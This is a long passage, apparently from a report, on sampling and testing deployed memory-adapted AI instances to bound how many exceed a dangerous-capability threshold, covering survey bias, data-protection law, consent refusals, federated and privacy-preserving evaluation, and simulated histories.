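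The survey's eight groups give unemployment figures that differ by more than chance would explain, even though each group represents the whole country. In 2014 and 2015, the number of unemployed people estimated from households in their first month was 14% above the average of the eight groups, while the estimate from households in their seventh month was 8% below it. Possible causes include changes in who answers and in whether interviews take place in person or by telephone. Respondents may also learn that some answers lead to more questions, and avoid those answers.

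If a bias of this kind stays constant, it largely cancels out of monthly changes, because each month's sample has one group at every stage. But Krueger, Mas and Niu, in *The evolution of rotation group bias*, found that the bias had grown over time, probably in part because fewer people respond. Compositing can add bias too. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that compositing lowered the estimated number of unemployed people by more than 100,000 on average in 2014 and 2015.

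### When the panel no longer matches the fleet

Suppose 5% of users leave each quarter and the same number join. After a year, 19% of a fixed panel will have left, and 19% of the fleet, or 1.9 million instances, will have joined too late to be selected. Even perfect results from the remaining panel would not bound the share among those newer instances.

Household surveys have a similar problem. Cheng notes in *Overview of Current Population Survey Methodology* that households in their eighth interview come from an address list that is 16 months old. The Census Bureau adds newly built homes to its sampling frame. If new residents have moved into a sampled home, its interviewers talk to them instead.

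The assessor can also sample from the instances that have joined since the previous round and treat them as a separate stratum. If a user deletes all stored memories, the instance should stay in the panel, because the deletion is a real change in the fleet. Dropping such instances would leave only those whose users have never cleared their memories. Closed accounts, by contrast, no longer belong to the current fleet, but the assessor should compare their last scores with those of the remaining instances to see whether capable instances leave more often. Users who refuse repeated testing could distort the panel in the same way.

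With a fixed panel, the provider also knows which instances will be tested next time, so it could clean up those 2,000 memories and leave the rest alone. This is another reason to draw new instances, and to keep the next selection secret until the provider has frozen the snapshots.

### Learning from the test

An instance with memory may save the test tasks and its solutions, much as people remember survey questions. In its basic setup, *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) tests agents that read from a memory that stays fixed throughout the test. When the tasks differ from earlier ones, the memory updates after each task. Updating tests whether a memory design can adapt, but it also changes the instance during the test.

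Testing a frozen snapshot avoids this if the assessor discards the copy afterwards. The provider also has to keep the test conversations out of any logs it uses for training, or a later base model could learn the answers, which would affect every instance built on it.

New tasks in each round reduce this risk but could be harder or easier than the old ones. The Census Bureau faced a similar problem when it introduced an automated questionnaire in the 1990s, and it ran a parallel survey beforehand to check for differences. An assessor can run both versions of the test on copies of the same snapshots. If more of them score above the threshold on the new version, the difference comes from the test rather than from a change in the fleet.

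### How long a result stays valid

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that success on one task shows that memory helped that time, but not that the gain will last. A result below the threshold can also go out of date. The assessor can set an expiry date by assuming a rate at which instances cross the threshold.

Let $U$ be the upper bound at the time of the snapshot, $L$ the largest tolerable share, and $\lambda$ the share of the fleet that rises above the threshold each month. The result then stays valid for about

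$$t=\frac{L-U}{\lambda}$$

months. This ignores instances that fall back below the threshold, so it gives a cautious answer. The rate should also include new users whose instances are above the threshold from the start.

A panel can supply a value for $\lambda$. Suppose 2,000 instances are all below the threshold in two rounds three months apart. With 97.5% confidence for each statement, at most 0.18% of the fleet was above the threshold at the second snapshot, and at most 0.18% crossed it during the quarter. If the tolerable share is 0.5%, the result stays valid for about five months, or less than six weeks if the crossing rate is four times as high. This period starts at the second snapshot, so an assessor who takes six weeks to finish the tests has six weeks less to use the result.

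The formula assumes a constant crossing rate, but a new base model or a better way of writing skills could change that rate suddenly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, calls for version control and regression testing when learning changes a model's parameters. A new base model or a major change to the memory software should therefore end the validity period immediately. The assessor might also test fast-changing groups more often than the rest of the fleet.

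### Correcting for repeated rounds

Suppose the assessor tests each round's results at the 5% level and raises an alarm whenever the share appears to have risen above an agreed figure. Even if the true share stays at that figure, up to 19% of four-round programmes and up to 46% of twelve-round programmes would produce at least one false alarm. Upper bounds have the same problem.

As with several capabilities tested at once, the assessor can divide the 5% error rate among the rounds, which leaves about 0.4% for each of twelve rounds. If the assessor uses a fixed panel to compare each round with the previous one, the smallest rise that triggers an alarm increases from 0.23 to 0.37 points. This division works even though the rounds share instances.

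Many monitoring programmes have no planned last round, and dividing a 5% false-alarm allowance among an unlimited number of rounds would eventually make an alarm almost impossible. A practical alternative is to allow 5% per year, or 1.25% per quarterly round, so that an unchanged fleet would have a false alarm in at most about one year in twenty. The upper bound after 2,000 clean tests would rise from 0.15% to 0.22%.

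A stricter rule also delays alarms about real increases. For a severe capability, the assessor could keep the 5% level in each round and respond to an alarm by testing a new random sample, much as factory inspectors tighten inspection after failures. A false alarm then leads to some extra tests, which seems better than waiting another quarter to respond to a real increase.

### Growth, new users and base-model updates

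Suppose the true share of instances above the threshold rises from 1.0% to 1.6% in a year, during which 20% of users leave and an equal number join. In the first round, the share was 1.0% among both those who later left and those who stayed. In the second, it is 1.3% among those who stayed and 2.8% among the newcomers. Growth among continuing instances accounts for $0.8\times0.3$, or 0.24 points, of the rise. The other 0.36 points come from newcomers replacing the users who left. A fixed panel would show only the rise from 1.0% to 1.3%, while fresh samples analysed as a whole would show the full rise but not how much of it came from turnover.

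If the provider also updated the base model that year, the continuing instances may have improved because of the new model, because of what their memories gained, or both. An assessor who has been allowed to keep the old snapshots can run each set of memories with each model:

| Share above the threshold, continuing instances | Old base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| Memories from the first round | 1.00% | 1.20% |
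| Memories from the second round | 1.05% | 1.30% |

The update raises the share by 0.20 points with the old memories and by 0.25 with the new ones. A year of added memory raises it by 0.05 points with the old model and by 0.10 with the new one, so the new model benefits more from the stored memories. Employment surveys can't make this comparison, because nobody can interview last year's household under this year's conditions.

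Differences this small would be hard to measure, because 0.1 percentage points of the roughly 1,600 remaining panel members is fewer than two instances. Average scores would show growth much more clearly because they use information from every instance, but they could miss a change confined to a few instances near the threshold. The method also works better for memories than for adapters, because an adapter trained for one base model may not run on the next. If a tenant has to retrain its adapter after an update, the assessor can measure the combined effect but may be unable to separate the effect of the update from that of the retraining.

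## What do data-protection rules let an assessor see?

Every sampling plan so far assumes that the assessor may copy and test any instance the random draw selects. For a personal instance, this means copying a file of notes about someone's life. European law allows this under certain conditions, the strictest of which will often lead the assessor to ask users for permission. Some users will refuse, and refusals can weaken an upper bound far more than a small sample does.

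### Why a stored memory is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, note that applications typically store what they save about users in identifiable, searchable form, much like an ordinary database of personal information. In their example, a user whose gluten allergy is already on record asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic. Its memory now contains health information, a fact about another person and a false inference. If the user had also asked for help with campaign leaflets, the memory would probably reveal political opinions too.

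Deleting the user's name may not be enough to make a memory anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, opened its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for comment until 30 October. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. A combination of details can make this possible, so a memory that mentions a job, a small town and a rare illness could single out its owner.

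### What the GDPR requires of a sampling plan

The assessor first needs a legal basis. A private company can rely on a legitimate interest if it passes the three-step test in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest, a balance that depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The opinion mentions better threat detection in an information system as a possible interest, which helps the case for capability testing. But the danger from adapted instances is still mostly hypothetical, so a regulator might find the interest too speculative. A government testing institute can't use this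 basis for its official tasks and would need a law that assigns it those tasks.

The necessity step overlaps with *data minimisation*, the rule that an organisation should process only the personal data it needs. Sample-size calculations help by showing why an assessor needs only 299 memories, not 10 million. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) tell developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and a regulator could reasonably ask an assessor why simulated users wouldn't be enough. The best answer is that only real instances can show how common a capability is. Screening by topic is harder to defend because it means processing all 10 million memories to choose a few thousand. Screening only by memory size would reveal much less personal data.

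*Purpose limitation* restricts new uses of existing data. The provider stored the notes to personalise answers, so using them to test for dangerous capabilities needs to be compatible with that purpose. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible if there are proper safeguards, but its recitals describe statistical results as aggregate figures that nobody uses to make decisions about particular people. An estimate of the share of instances above the threshold fits that description, but the provider needs a separate justification for acting on individual findings, such as switching off one user's memory because their instance was flagged.

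The hardest rules concern *special categories* of data, which include health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. As the EDPB notes, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that when a dataset is collected in bulk without separating the items, the prohibition covers all of it if even one item is sensitive. Copying whole memories looks similar, and a sample of 299 would almost certainly include some with notes about illness. The research and public-interest exceptions apply only if EU or national law provides for the processing. Without such a law, the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent, but the user can't consent on behalf of a friend whose illness appears in the notes.

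An assessor who plans to test memories like these will probably need a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment should cover how long copies are kept. Old snapshots are useful for later comparisons, but each one is another copy of someone's notes that the provider may have to find and delete on request.

### Amendments under negotiation

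The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing one.

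The Council's text, as described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), would add an article confirming that companies can rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. People would have a right to object to any such processing, whatever its legal basis. An exception would allow sensitive data only as an incidental residue in training data. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This exception seems a poor fit for memories, which often store details such as a user's allergy on purpose.

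None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final text could differ from the Council's. An assessor planning a sample now should work from the current GDPR.

### Provider, tenant and assessor

The GDPR distinguishes between a *controller*, who decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor*, who acts on the controller's behalf. The provider is normally the controller for personal instances. For a business tenant's data, the tenant is usually the controller, and the provider may process the data only on the tenant's instructions. A provider that decided on its own to test tenants' adapters on personal data would be acting as a controller and would need its own legal basis.

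Whether an outside assessor can treat data as anonymous depends on who directs the work. In one EDPB example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency works for the retailer, which can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. In another, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. The institute decides for itself what to do with the records, so they may be anonymous from its perspective. An independent assessor could likewise argue that a memory stripped of identifying details is anonymous from its perspective, but an assessor hired to carry out the provider's plan could not.

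A signed promise not to identify anyone is not enough to make the data anonymous. The EDPB says a contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures. The provider must still tell users who receives their data, even if the recipient can't identify them.

US rules are more fragmented, because there is no general federal privacy law. California's consumer privacy act gives people a right to correct personal information. Loomba and Leong add that it covers inferences used to profile someone, so a false conclusion about an allergy could be regulated like something the user said. For tenants, the contract may be a bigger obstacle than any statute. Enterprise agreements commonly let the provider use a customer's data only to deliver the service, and for some products the provider promises to keep tuned models inside the customer's own systems. An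 assessor would then need the tenant's permission even for an adapter that contained no personal data.

### Is an adapter personal data?

An adapter consists of numbers, but it may still reproduce personal data from its training. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous, because national authorities had no common position. The board answered that they are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case.

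Some models are personal data by design. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice, and any model built to answer questions about specific people in its training data. An adapter trained to imitate one user's writing seems close to the first, and a human-resources adapter that answers questions about named employees is an example of the second.

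For other models, the test is whether there is only an insignificant chance that someone could obtain training data about an identifiable person, through extraction or ordinary queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. A tenant's adapter trained on tax rulings might pass, while one trained on unedited customer emails might not. The provider has to supply evidence, such as the results of attempted extraction attacks. Until that evidence exists, an assessor should treat an adapter trained on personal data as personal data.

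### Two precedents for sampling user data

A provider can sample its own users without researchers reading what they wrote. In a study of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to label requests, then analysed the aggregated results. They used a 3% sample of users to study growth and a 4% sample to compare types of task. To estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task, they used a 0.1% random sample of individual accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train models on their data.

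The random draw supports conclusions about people who allowed training, but extending them to everyone else requires assuming that the two groups send similar tasks. An interval based on the sample would not show whether that assumption is wrong. The study is an easier case than an outside capability assessment because OpenAI analysed its own data, and the two university researchers were its paid contractors. A capability test also has to load the memory and run the instance, whereas a classifier only has to label a message.

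The second precedent is a copyright case in which the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and sought ChatGPT conversations to see how often it reproduced their articles. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they first asked for 120 million conversations and that OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. The law firm Pearl Cohen reports that OpenAI later offered only the conversations that matched search terms related to the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, because conversations that didn't reproduce the articles could also be relevant to its fair-use defence. An assessor similarly needs unflagged instances because they could also be relevant to the assessment.

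Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports OpenAI's argument that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the ruling on 5 January 2026. He distinguished the conversations from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily disclosed them to OpenAI.

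The order shows that a US court can regard a large sample of private conversations as proportionate, even without asking each user. But it rests on the court's power to make parties in a lawsuit produce evidence, and an assessor has no such power. It also covered stored text rather than working instances.

The dispute that followed illustrates the risk of letting the provider prepare the sample. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and hiding its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов adds that they accused it of replacing millions of conversations in the sample, and that the version it delivered was reportedly too heavily redacted to use. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the need to protect users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse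 américain et OpenAI* (2026). In a capability test, replacing instances would invalidate the bound, and redacting an instance's memory could remove the notes that make it capable.

### What refusals do to a bound

Suppose 40% of personal users refuse testing, and 299 randomly chosen instances from the other 60% are all below the threshold. The upper bound for users who agree is 1%. The test gives no information about the 4 million instances whose users refused, so in the worst case all of them are above the threshold. The bound for the whole fleet is then

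$$0.4\times100\% + 0.6\times1\% = 40.6\%.$$

Replacing each user who refuses with another randomly chosen user restores the number of tests but doesn't remove any bias the refusals cause. A larger sample doesn't remove it either, unless the assessor makes some assumption about the people who refuse.

| Assumed upper limit for users who refuse | Fleet bound after 299 clean tests | Fleet bound after 2,995 clean tests |
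|---|---|---|
| Same as for users who agree | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Three times as high | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Ten times as high | 4.6% | 0.46% |
| All instances above the threshold | 40.6% | 40.1% |

The last row is very unlikely to be true, but the sample can't rule it out. The first row could also be badly wrong. Many people refuse because they dislike being studied, which may have nothing to do with capability, but others have instances whose memories are full of confidential security work, and someone deliberately building a dangerous instance has a strong reason to refuse. An assessor should publish the whole range and explain which assumption seems most reasonable.

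The choice of legal basis affects this bound because it changes how many people are left out. If the assessor can rely on a legitimate interest and only 2% of users object, the worst case after 299 clean tests is about 3%. A worst-case bound of 1% is possible only if fewer than 1% of users refuse, and at a refusal rate of 0.5% it would take 595 clean tests. Few studies that ask for consent could expect a refusal rate that low.

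### Weighting and its limits

Survey statisticians often correct for refusals by giving more weight to groups that took part less often. If 10% of a group agrees to take part, each tested member also represents nine who refused.

The earlier fleet had 10,000 instances above the threshold, all belonging to a group of 20,000 security researchers. If 90% of the researchers refuse testing, whether or not their instances are capable, compared with 40% of users overall, only 1,000 capable instances remain among the 6 million available. A sample of 2,995 would then contain no capable instances 61% of the time, and the assessor would wrongly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of all instances are above the threshold. With a random sample of the same size from the whole fleet, this would happen only 5% of the time.

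An assessor who can identify the researchers can sample them separately and weight the results by the group's true size. If 90% refuse whether or not their instance is capable, half of those who agree have a capable instance, and the estimate for the group is correctly 10,000. But if researchers with capable instances refuse 95% of the time and the others 85%, the overall refusal rate is still 90%, while only a quarter of those who agree have a capable instance. Weighting would then give an estimate of 5,000, half the true number, and the assessor couldn't detect the error from the results.

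Weighting also requires information about people who refused. The provider may know how old their accounts are and how much memory they store, but these may have little to do with why people refuse. Finding out which users do security research could mean reading the memories they asked the provider not to examine.

### Getting more people to agree

An assessor can limit consent requests to the people whose instances are randomly selected. If 60% agree, about 500 invitations should produce 299 tests, few enough that the assessor can explain the study properly and pay each participant. Payment must still leave users a real choice. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give, so a provider can't switch off an AI instance's memory because its user refuses. Payment may also attract casual users more than security consultants, which would raise the response rate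 without making the sample more representative.

A user who receives the invitation could also delete incriminating notes before agreeing. Taking the snapshot before sending the invitation would prevent this, but the provider would be copying the data before the user consents and would need another legal basis. It could keep the copy within its own systems and delete it at once if the user refuses.

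Asking a second time can show whether people who refuse differ from those who agree. The assessor picks some of the refusers at random and offers better terms, such as a higher payment or a test in which nobody outside the provider sees the memory. If half of them agree, the unknown part of the fleet shrinks from 40% to 20%. The worst-case bound then falls to about 21%, provided all the tests are clean and both groups are tested enough. More usefully, if capable instances are much more common among people who agree only when asked again, the assessor has good reason to distrust the first row of the table. People who have formally objected should not be asked again.

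Refusals matter even more among tenants, because each one can exclude thousands of users. If 40 of the 400 tenants refuse and the assessor tests the other 360 and finds no adapter above the threshold, up to 40 adapters could still exceed it. At the average of 5,000 staff per tenant, those 40 would serve 200,000 people, and far more if the largest companies had refused. The provider can avoid this by making capability testing a condition of hosting an adapter, although customers with very confidential data might then choose another provider.

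## How can instances be tested without exporting users' memory?

Some users refuse testing because they don't want strangers to copy their AI's memory. An assessor can avoid this by running the test where the memory is stored and collecting only a score or a yes-or-no result. Phone makers have used this method, called *federated evaluation*, for years to check small models on customers' phones. It still processes personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis and some users will opt out. Capability tests raise problems that testing a phone's keyboard model does not, and most of these seem easier to solve in a sealed part of the provider's data centre than on a phone.

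### Sending the test to the instance

For a personal instance, the procedure would go like this:

1. The assessor supplies the tasks and the grading program, and a random draw selects the instances.
2. The phone or server that holds a selected instance makes a frozen copy of it.
3. The copy attempts the tasks, and the grading program scores its answers on the same machine.
4. The machine deletes the copy and the answers, and sends back a 1 if the score reached the threshold or a 0 if it didn't.
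5. The assessor adds up the results.

A tenant can run the same steps inside its own cloud environment, so neither its adapter nor its documents leave the company.

Google did something similar with its phone keyboard. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicts the next word. Each phone trained a personal copy on the older 80% of its owner's stored typing, compared it with the shared model on the newest 20%, and uploaded only accuracy figures. More than 300,000 phones reported results. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. The researchers measured that share without reading anyone's messages. The average would have been a poor guide to it, since in another comparison the settings with the lower average gain helped more users improve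 by at least two points, 39% against 29%.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general system that Apple built. Each phone downloads a list of tasks and randomly decides whether to run one, at a rate the server sets. The sample is random, but it includes only phones whose owners have opted in, and only while they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server also closes a task once enough results have arrived, and ignores late ones. A phone with a large memory to search would take longer to run a capability test, so it would be more likely to finish late or be interrupted. An assessor would therefore have to wait for every selected instance and treat the missing ones like refusals.

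Apple's experience with speech recognition also shows how hard it is to grade answers that nobody may read. The phones had no correct transcripts, so they estimated the error rate from the recogniser's own confidence. The estimate was 14.4% on 10,000 requests and settled at about 13% only with 100,000 or more. Apple's engineers could check this method on 3,654 requests that had human transcripts, where the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%. An assessor would need a similar set of answers that people may read to check an automatic grader.

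More recent uses are similarly narrow. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) reports that an app-selection model trained across devices scored 89.86% on its main metric, versus 89.18% for the baseline. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe plans to measure how often Android's on-device safety classifiers are right. None of these projects tests an agent for a dangerous capability.

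The results also have to combine correctly. *FLAM* (2026) shows that some metrics are wrong when a server combines participants' finished scores, so it has participants send quantities that the server can add up. To estimate the share of instances above the threshold, each instance only needs to send a 1 or 0, with a separate total for each stratum so that the assessor can weight the strata afterwards. To measure the spread of scores as well, the assessor would need each instance to send its score and the square of that score.

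### Learning the total but not the answers

A yes-or-no result is sensitive too, since a yes could mark someone as the owner of a dangerous assistant. *Secure aggregation* lets a server compute a total without seeing the individual results. Suppose instances A, B and C have the results 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each pair shares a secret random number, which one adds to its result and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 17 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and 8 for B and C, then A sends 57, B sends −8 and C sends −48. Each message looks random, but the three add up to 1, the number of findings.

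According to Paulik and colleagues, the resources one such protocol needs grow with the square of the number of devices, which limits groups to hundreds. Older protocols also need phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. In Gascón and Raykova's newer protocol, each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server adds up the messages while still encrypted, and small committees of phones supply hints that let it decrypt only the total.

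A total can still reveal one person's result. If a group of 1,000 instances has three findings and the same group without one member has two, that member had a finding. An attacker could also fill a group with fake devices that all report 0, so that the total is the one real person's answer. Preventing this requires adding random noise, which makes the total less precise.

### Protected hardware

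Running a language model on someone's memory is much more complex than adding up results. The best available tool for it is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its working memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a process called *attestation*. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes how a phone compares this fingerprint with that of code outsiders can inspect, and sends its data only if the two match.

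*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses such hardware to study its Recorder app. Phones whose owners have opted in upload encrypted transcripts. A small Gemma model sorts each transcript by topic inside the protected environment, and only totals with added noise leave it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) adds that each upload carries a list of the programs allowed to process it. A separate key service, also in protected hardware, gives decryption keys only to those programs. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model in the same environment could grade an on-device model's output. Such grading is most of what a capability assessor needs.

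In the invented fleet, the provider could load a frozen snapshot, the tasks and a grading model into one protected environment and release only the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for ordinary benchmarks. The prototype publishes a signed statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test questions. For an adapted instance, the statement would also have to cover the memory, skills and adapter.

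The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU) without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs with built-in protection. They also had to compress the model to fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, while the uncompressed version, which also had a different context size, scored 58.9%. A drop of that size could put a capable instance below the threshold, so the protected copy has to be the user's full system.

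The hardware can also leak data. Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find ways to infer protected data from side effects. Cheu and colleagues list the length of encrypted files, the timing of programs and patterns of memory access as examples. In Gascón and Raykova's design, individual results stay encrypted even inside the hardware. This protects the results while they are added up, but a model can't use notes that are still encrypted.

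### What privacy noise costs

*Differential privacy* limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. With a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Google used $\varepsilon=1$ for an example from Recorder, which makes that factor about 2.7.

Noise can enter at two points. In the more private version, each device randomises its own answer before sending it. At $\varepsilon=1$, it tells the truth with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%, and gives the opposite answer 27% of the time. With 100,000 instances and no capable ones among them, the assessor would receive about 26,900 false yeses. Subtracting the expected number, as with a test whose false-alarm rate is known, leaves a standard error of

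$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times0.27}{(0.73-0.27)^2\times100{,}000}}\approx0.30\text{ percentage points}.$$

Alternatively, the system computes the true total and adds noise once. At $\varepsilon = 1$, Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1.4, so it typically shifts the count by one or two instances.

| Noise at ε = 1, with 100,000 instances | Standard error from the noise | 95% upper bound if the estimate is zero |
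|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0030% |
| Added once to the total | 0.0014 points | 0.0036% |
| Added by each device | 0.30 points | 0.50% |

If each device randomises its result before reporting it, 100,000 tests are about as informative as 600 tests without noise. Setting an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of instances with a capability would take about 2.5 million instances, even if the estimated share were exactly zero. Apple uses this kind of noise to learn which requests for custom emoji are popular, and sets it so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. That threshold is sensible for finding popular emoji requests, but it would make the method useless for detecting a capability that few instances have.

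Adding noise to the total is far better, but the true total has to stay hidden until the noise is added. Protected hardware can hide it, or each device can add a tiny share of the noise before secure aggregation.

Even this noise matters in small samples. A bound of 1% would take 364 tests with a noisy total of zero, instead of 299 with an exact total of zero. In the earlier Neyman allocation, each light user's instance represented about 14,800 others, so an error of 1.4 findings in that stratum would shift the fleet estimate by 0.2 percentage points, twice the sampling error. Privacy loss also accumulates over repeated rounds. Someone whose instance is in four rounds at $\varepsilon=1$ can reach a total of $\varepsilon=4$.

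Differential privacy also hides the difference between no findings and one. That would defeat much of the purpose of testing for a severe capability, where one confirmed case calls for action. The assessor and the provider would need a separate rule, which users accept in advance, for disclosing a confirmed finding without noise.

### Private answers, secret questions and false scores

An instance's answers can reveal what it remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the memories. An instance working on a security task might mention its owner's employer or paste in part of a confidential program. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for less obvious leaks. It gives assistants three remembered statements that point to a sensitive attribute, then a routine job such as arranging a meal, and checks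 whether the reply hints at the attribute. The safest approach is to grade the answers where the instance runs and then delete them. But then nobody can review a surprising score, so people would have to check the grader on answers from users who agreed to share them.

The test questions also need protection. Anyone who controls a phone may be able to read the tasks it receives, and a good set of questions about biological weapons is dangerous in itself. A provider that obtains the questions could also train a later model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argued that existing methods did too little to protect evaluators' secrets.

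In a 2026 pilot that dealt with part of this problem, Google DeepMind and outside evaluators tested a small Gemini model in protected hardware (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

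The pilot involved two parties with secrets, but a test of a personal instance involves three: the provider, the assessor and the user. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), staff at the auditing organisation AVERI decrypted and judged the outputs in one of the evaluations. If a user's memory were loaded, those outputs would have to stay sealed. The evaluation also ran on a single GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet work together on a larger model.

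Phones have much tighter limits. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) reports that if an assistant keeps its working record of every past conversation, the records can grow to about the size of the model within weeks. An agent test of 50 tasks at 20 minutes each would take almost 17 hours, so running it while the phone charges overnight would take several nights. A phone could instead send the encrypted instance to a service such as Google's Private AI Compute. The memory would leave the phone, but no person could read it, because the service decrypts data only on attested machines that administrators cannot access.

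A returned score may also be false. A user could alter the software to report 0, and a provider could test a cleaned-up copy. False zeros have the same effect as misses, but the assessor can't estimate their rate from calibration instances. Signed results show which program ran on which files, but not that those files are the ones the user's assistant normally loads. Substitution would be harder if the provider published fingerprints of all 10 million snapshots before the draw and the protected program rejected any copy that didn't match. The assessor could then compare a few snapshots with the live instances of consenting users.

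### Paid volunteers

An assessor without the provider's help can pay people to run tests on their own accounts. Wang and colleagues paid 800 people $12 an hour in a study comparing assistants with and without user histories. At that rate, entering 50 tasks by hand at five minutes each would cost $50 per person, or about $150,000 for 2,995 people. Participants' patience is a tighter limit than money, because people dropped out of longer surveys in pilot tests and the researchers limited theirs to 13 prompts.

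Tests by volunteers can show how real memories affect instances in the product, and may find a capable instance. But volunteers are not a probability sample, so their results can't support a bound for the fleet. Testing on a live account also reveals the questions to the provider and may leave them in the instance's memory. The product may refuse a dangerous request that the instance could have completed, so the results can understate what the instance can do.

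People can donate their memories instead. Garimella collected 1,200 exported ChatGPT histories for *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*. Of these, 766 contained at least one memory, for a total of 12,112 memories, most of them mundane. An assessor could load donated memories into laboratory copies and run long tests without exposing the questions, although an export may omit something the product uses. These donors are also volunteers, so the objection to a fleet-wide bound still applies.

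### Simulated histories

Simulation uses no private data. In the test environments that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, an evaluator can script a system's experiences, have simulated users react to its answers, or let the system choose what to do next. Before release, the evaluator can repeat one history a hundred times, change a single detail, or imitate an attacker. This makes simulation much better than a fleet sample for finding out what causes a capability to develop and whether a determined user could produce it.

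Testing with simulated histories can't show how common a capability is among real users' instances. If 1% of simulated histories produce an instance above the capability threshold, the share among real instances may differ, because the designers chose which histories to create. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that a learning system might be chaotic, so that tiny differences in early experience grow into large differences in behaviour. Simulated histories would then be poor predictors of how real instances behave, even if they closely resembled real histories.

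Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of simulation, giving the model random past conversations, past conversations relevant to the question, or a short profile of the user. Real users' assistants gave more varied recommendations than the model did with either kind of conversation history, but the profiles tended to produce even more variety than real use did. An assessor who picked one method without checking it could therefore underestimate or overestimate the variety in real use.

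### Checking the simulation against real instances

Apple makes synthetic emails more realistic without collecting real ones. It generates emails on many topics and sends numerical summaries of them to the phones of users who have opted in. Each phone picks the synthetic email closest to a few of the user's real ones, and Apple learns only which were chosen most often. A provider could match simulated memories to real ones in the same way. This would help it simulate typical users, but the noise added for privacy would hide rare histories, which may matter most when testing for a dangerous capability.

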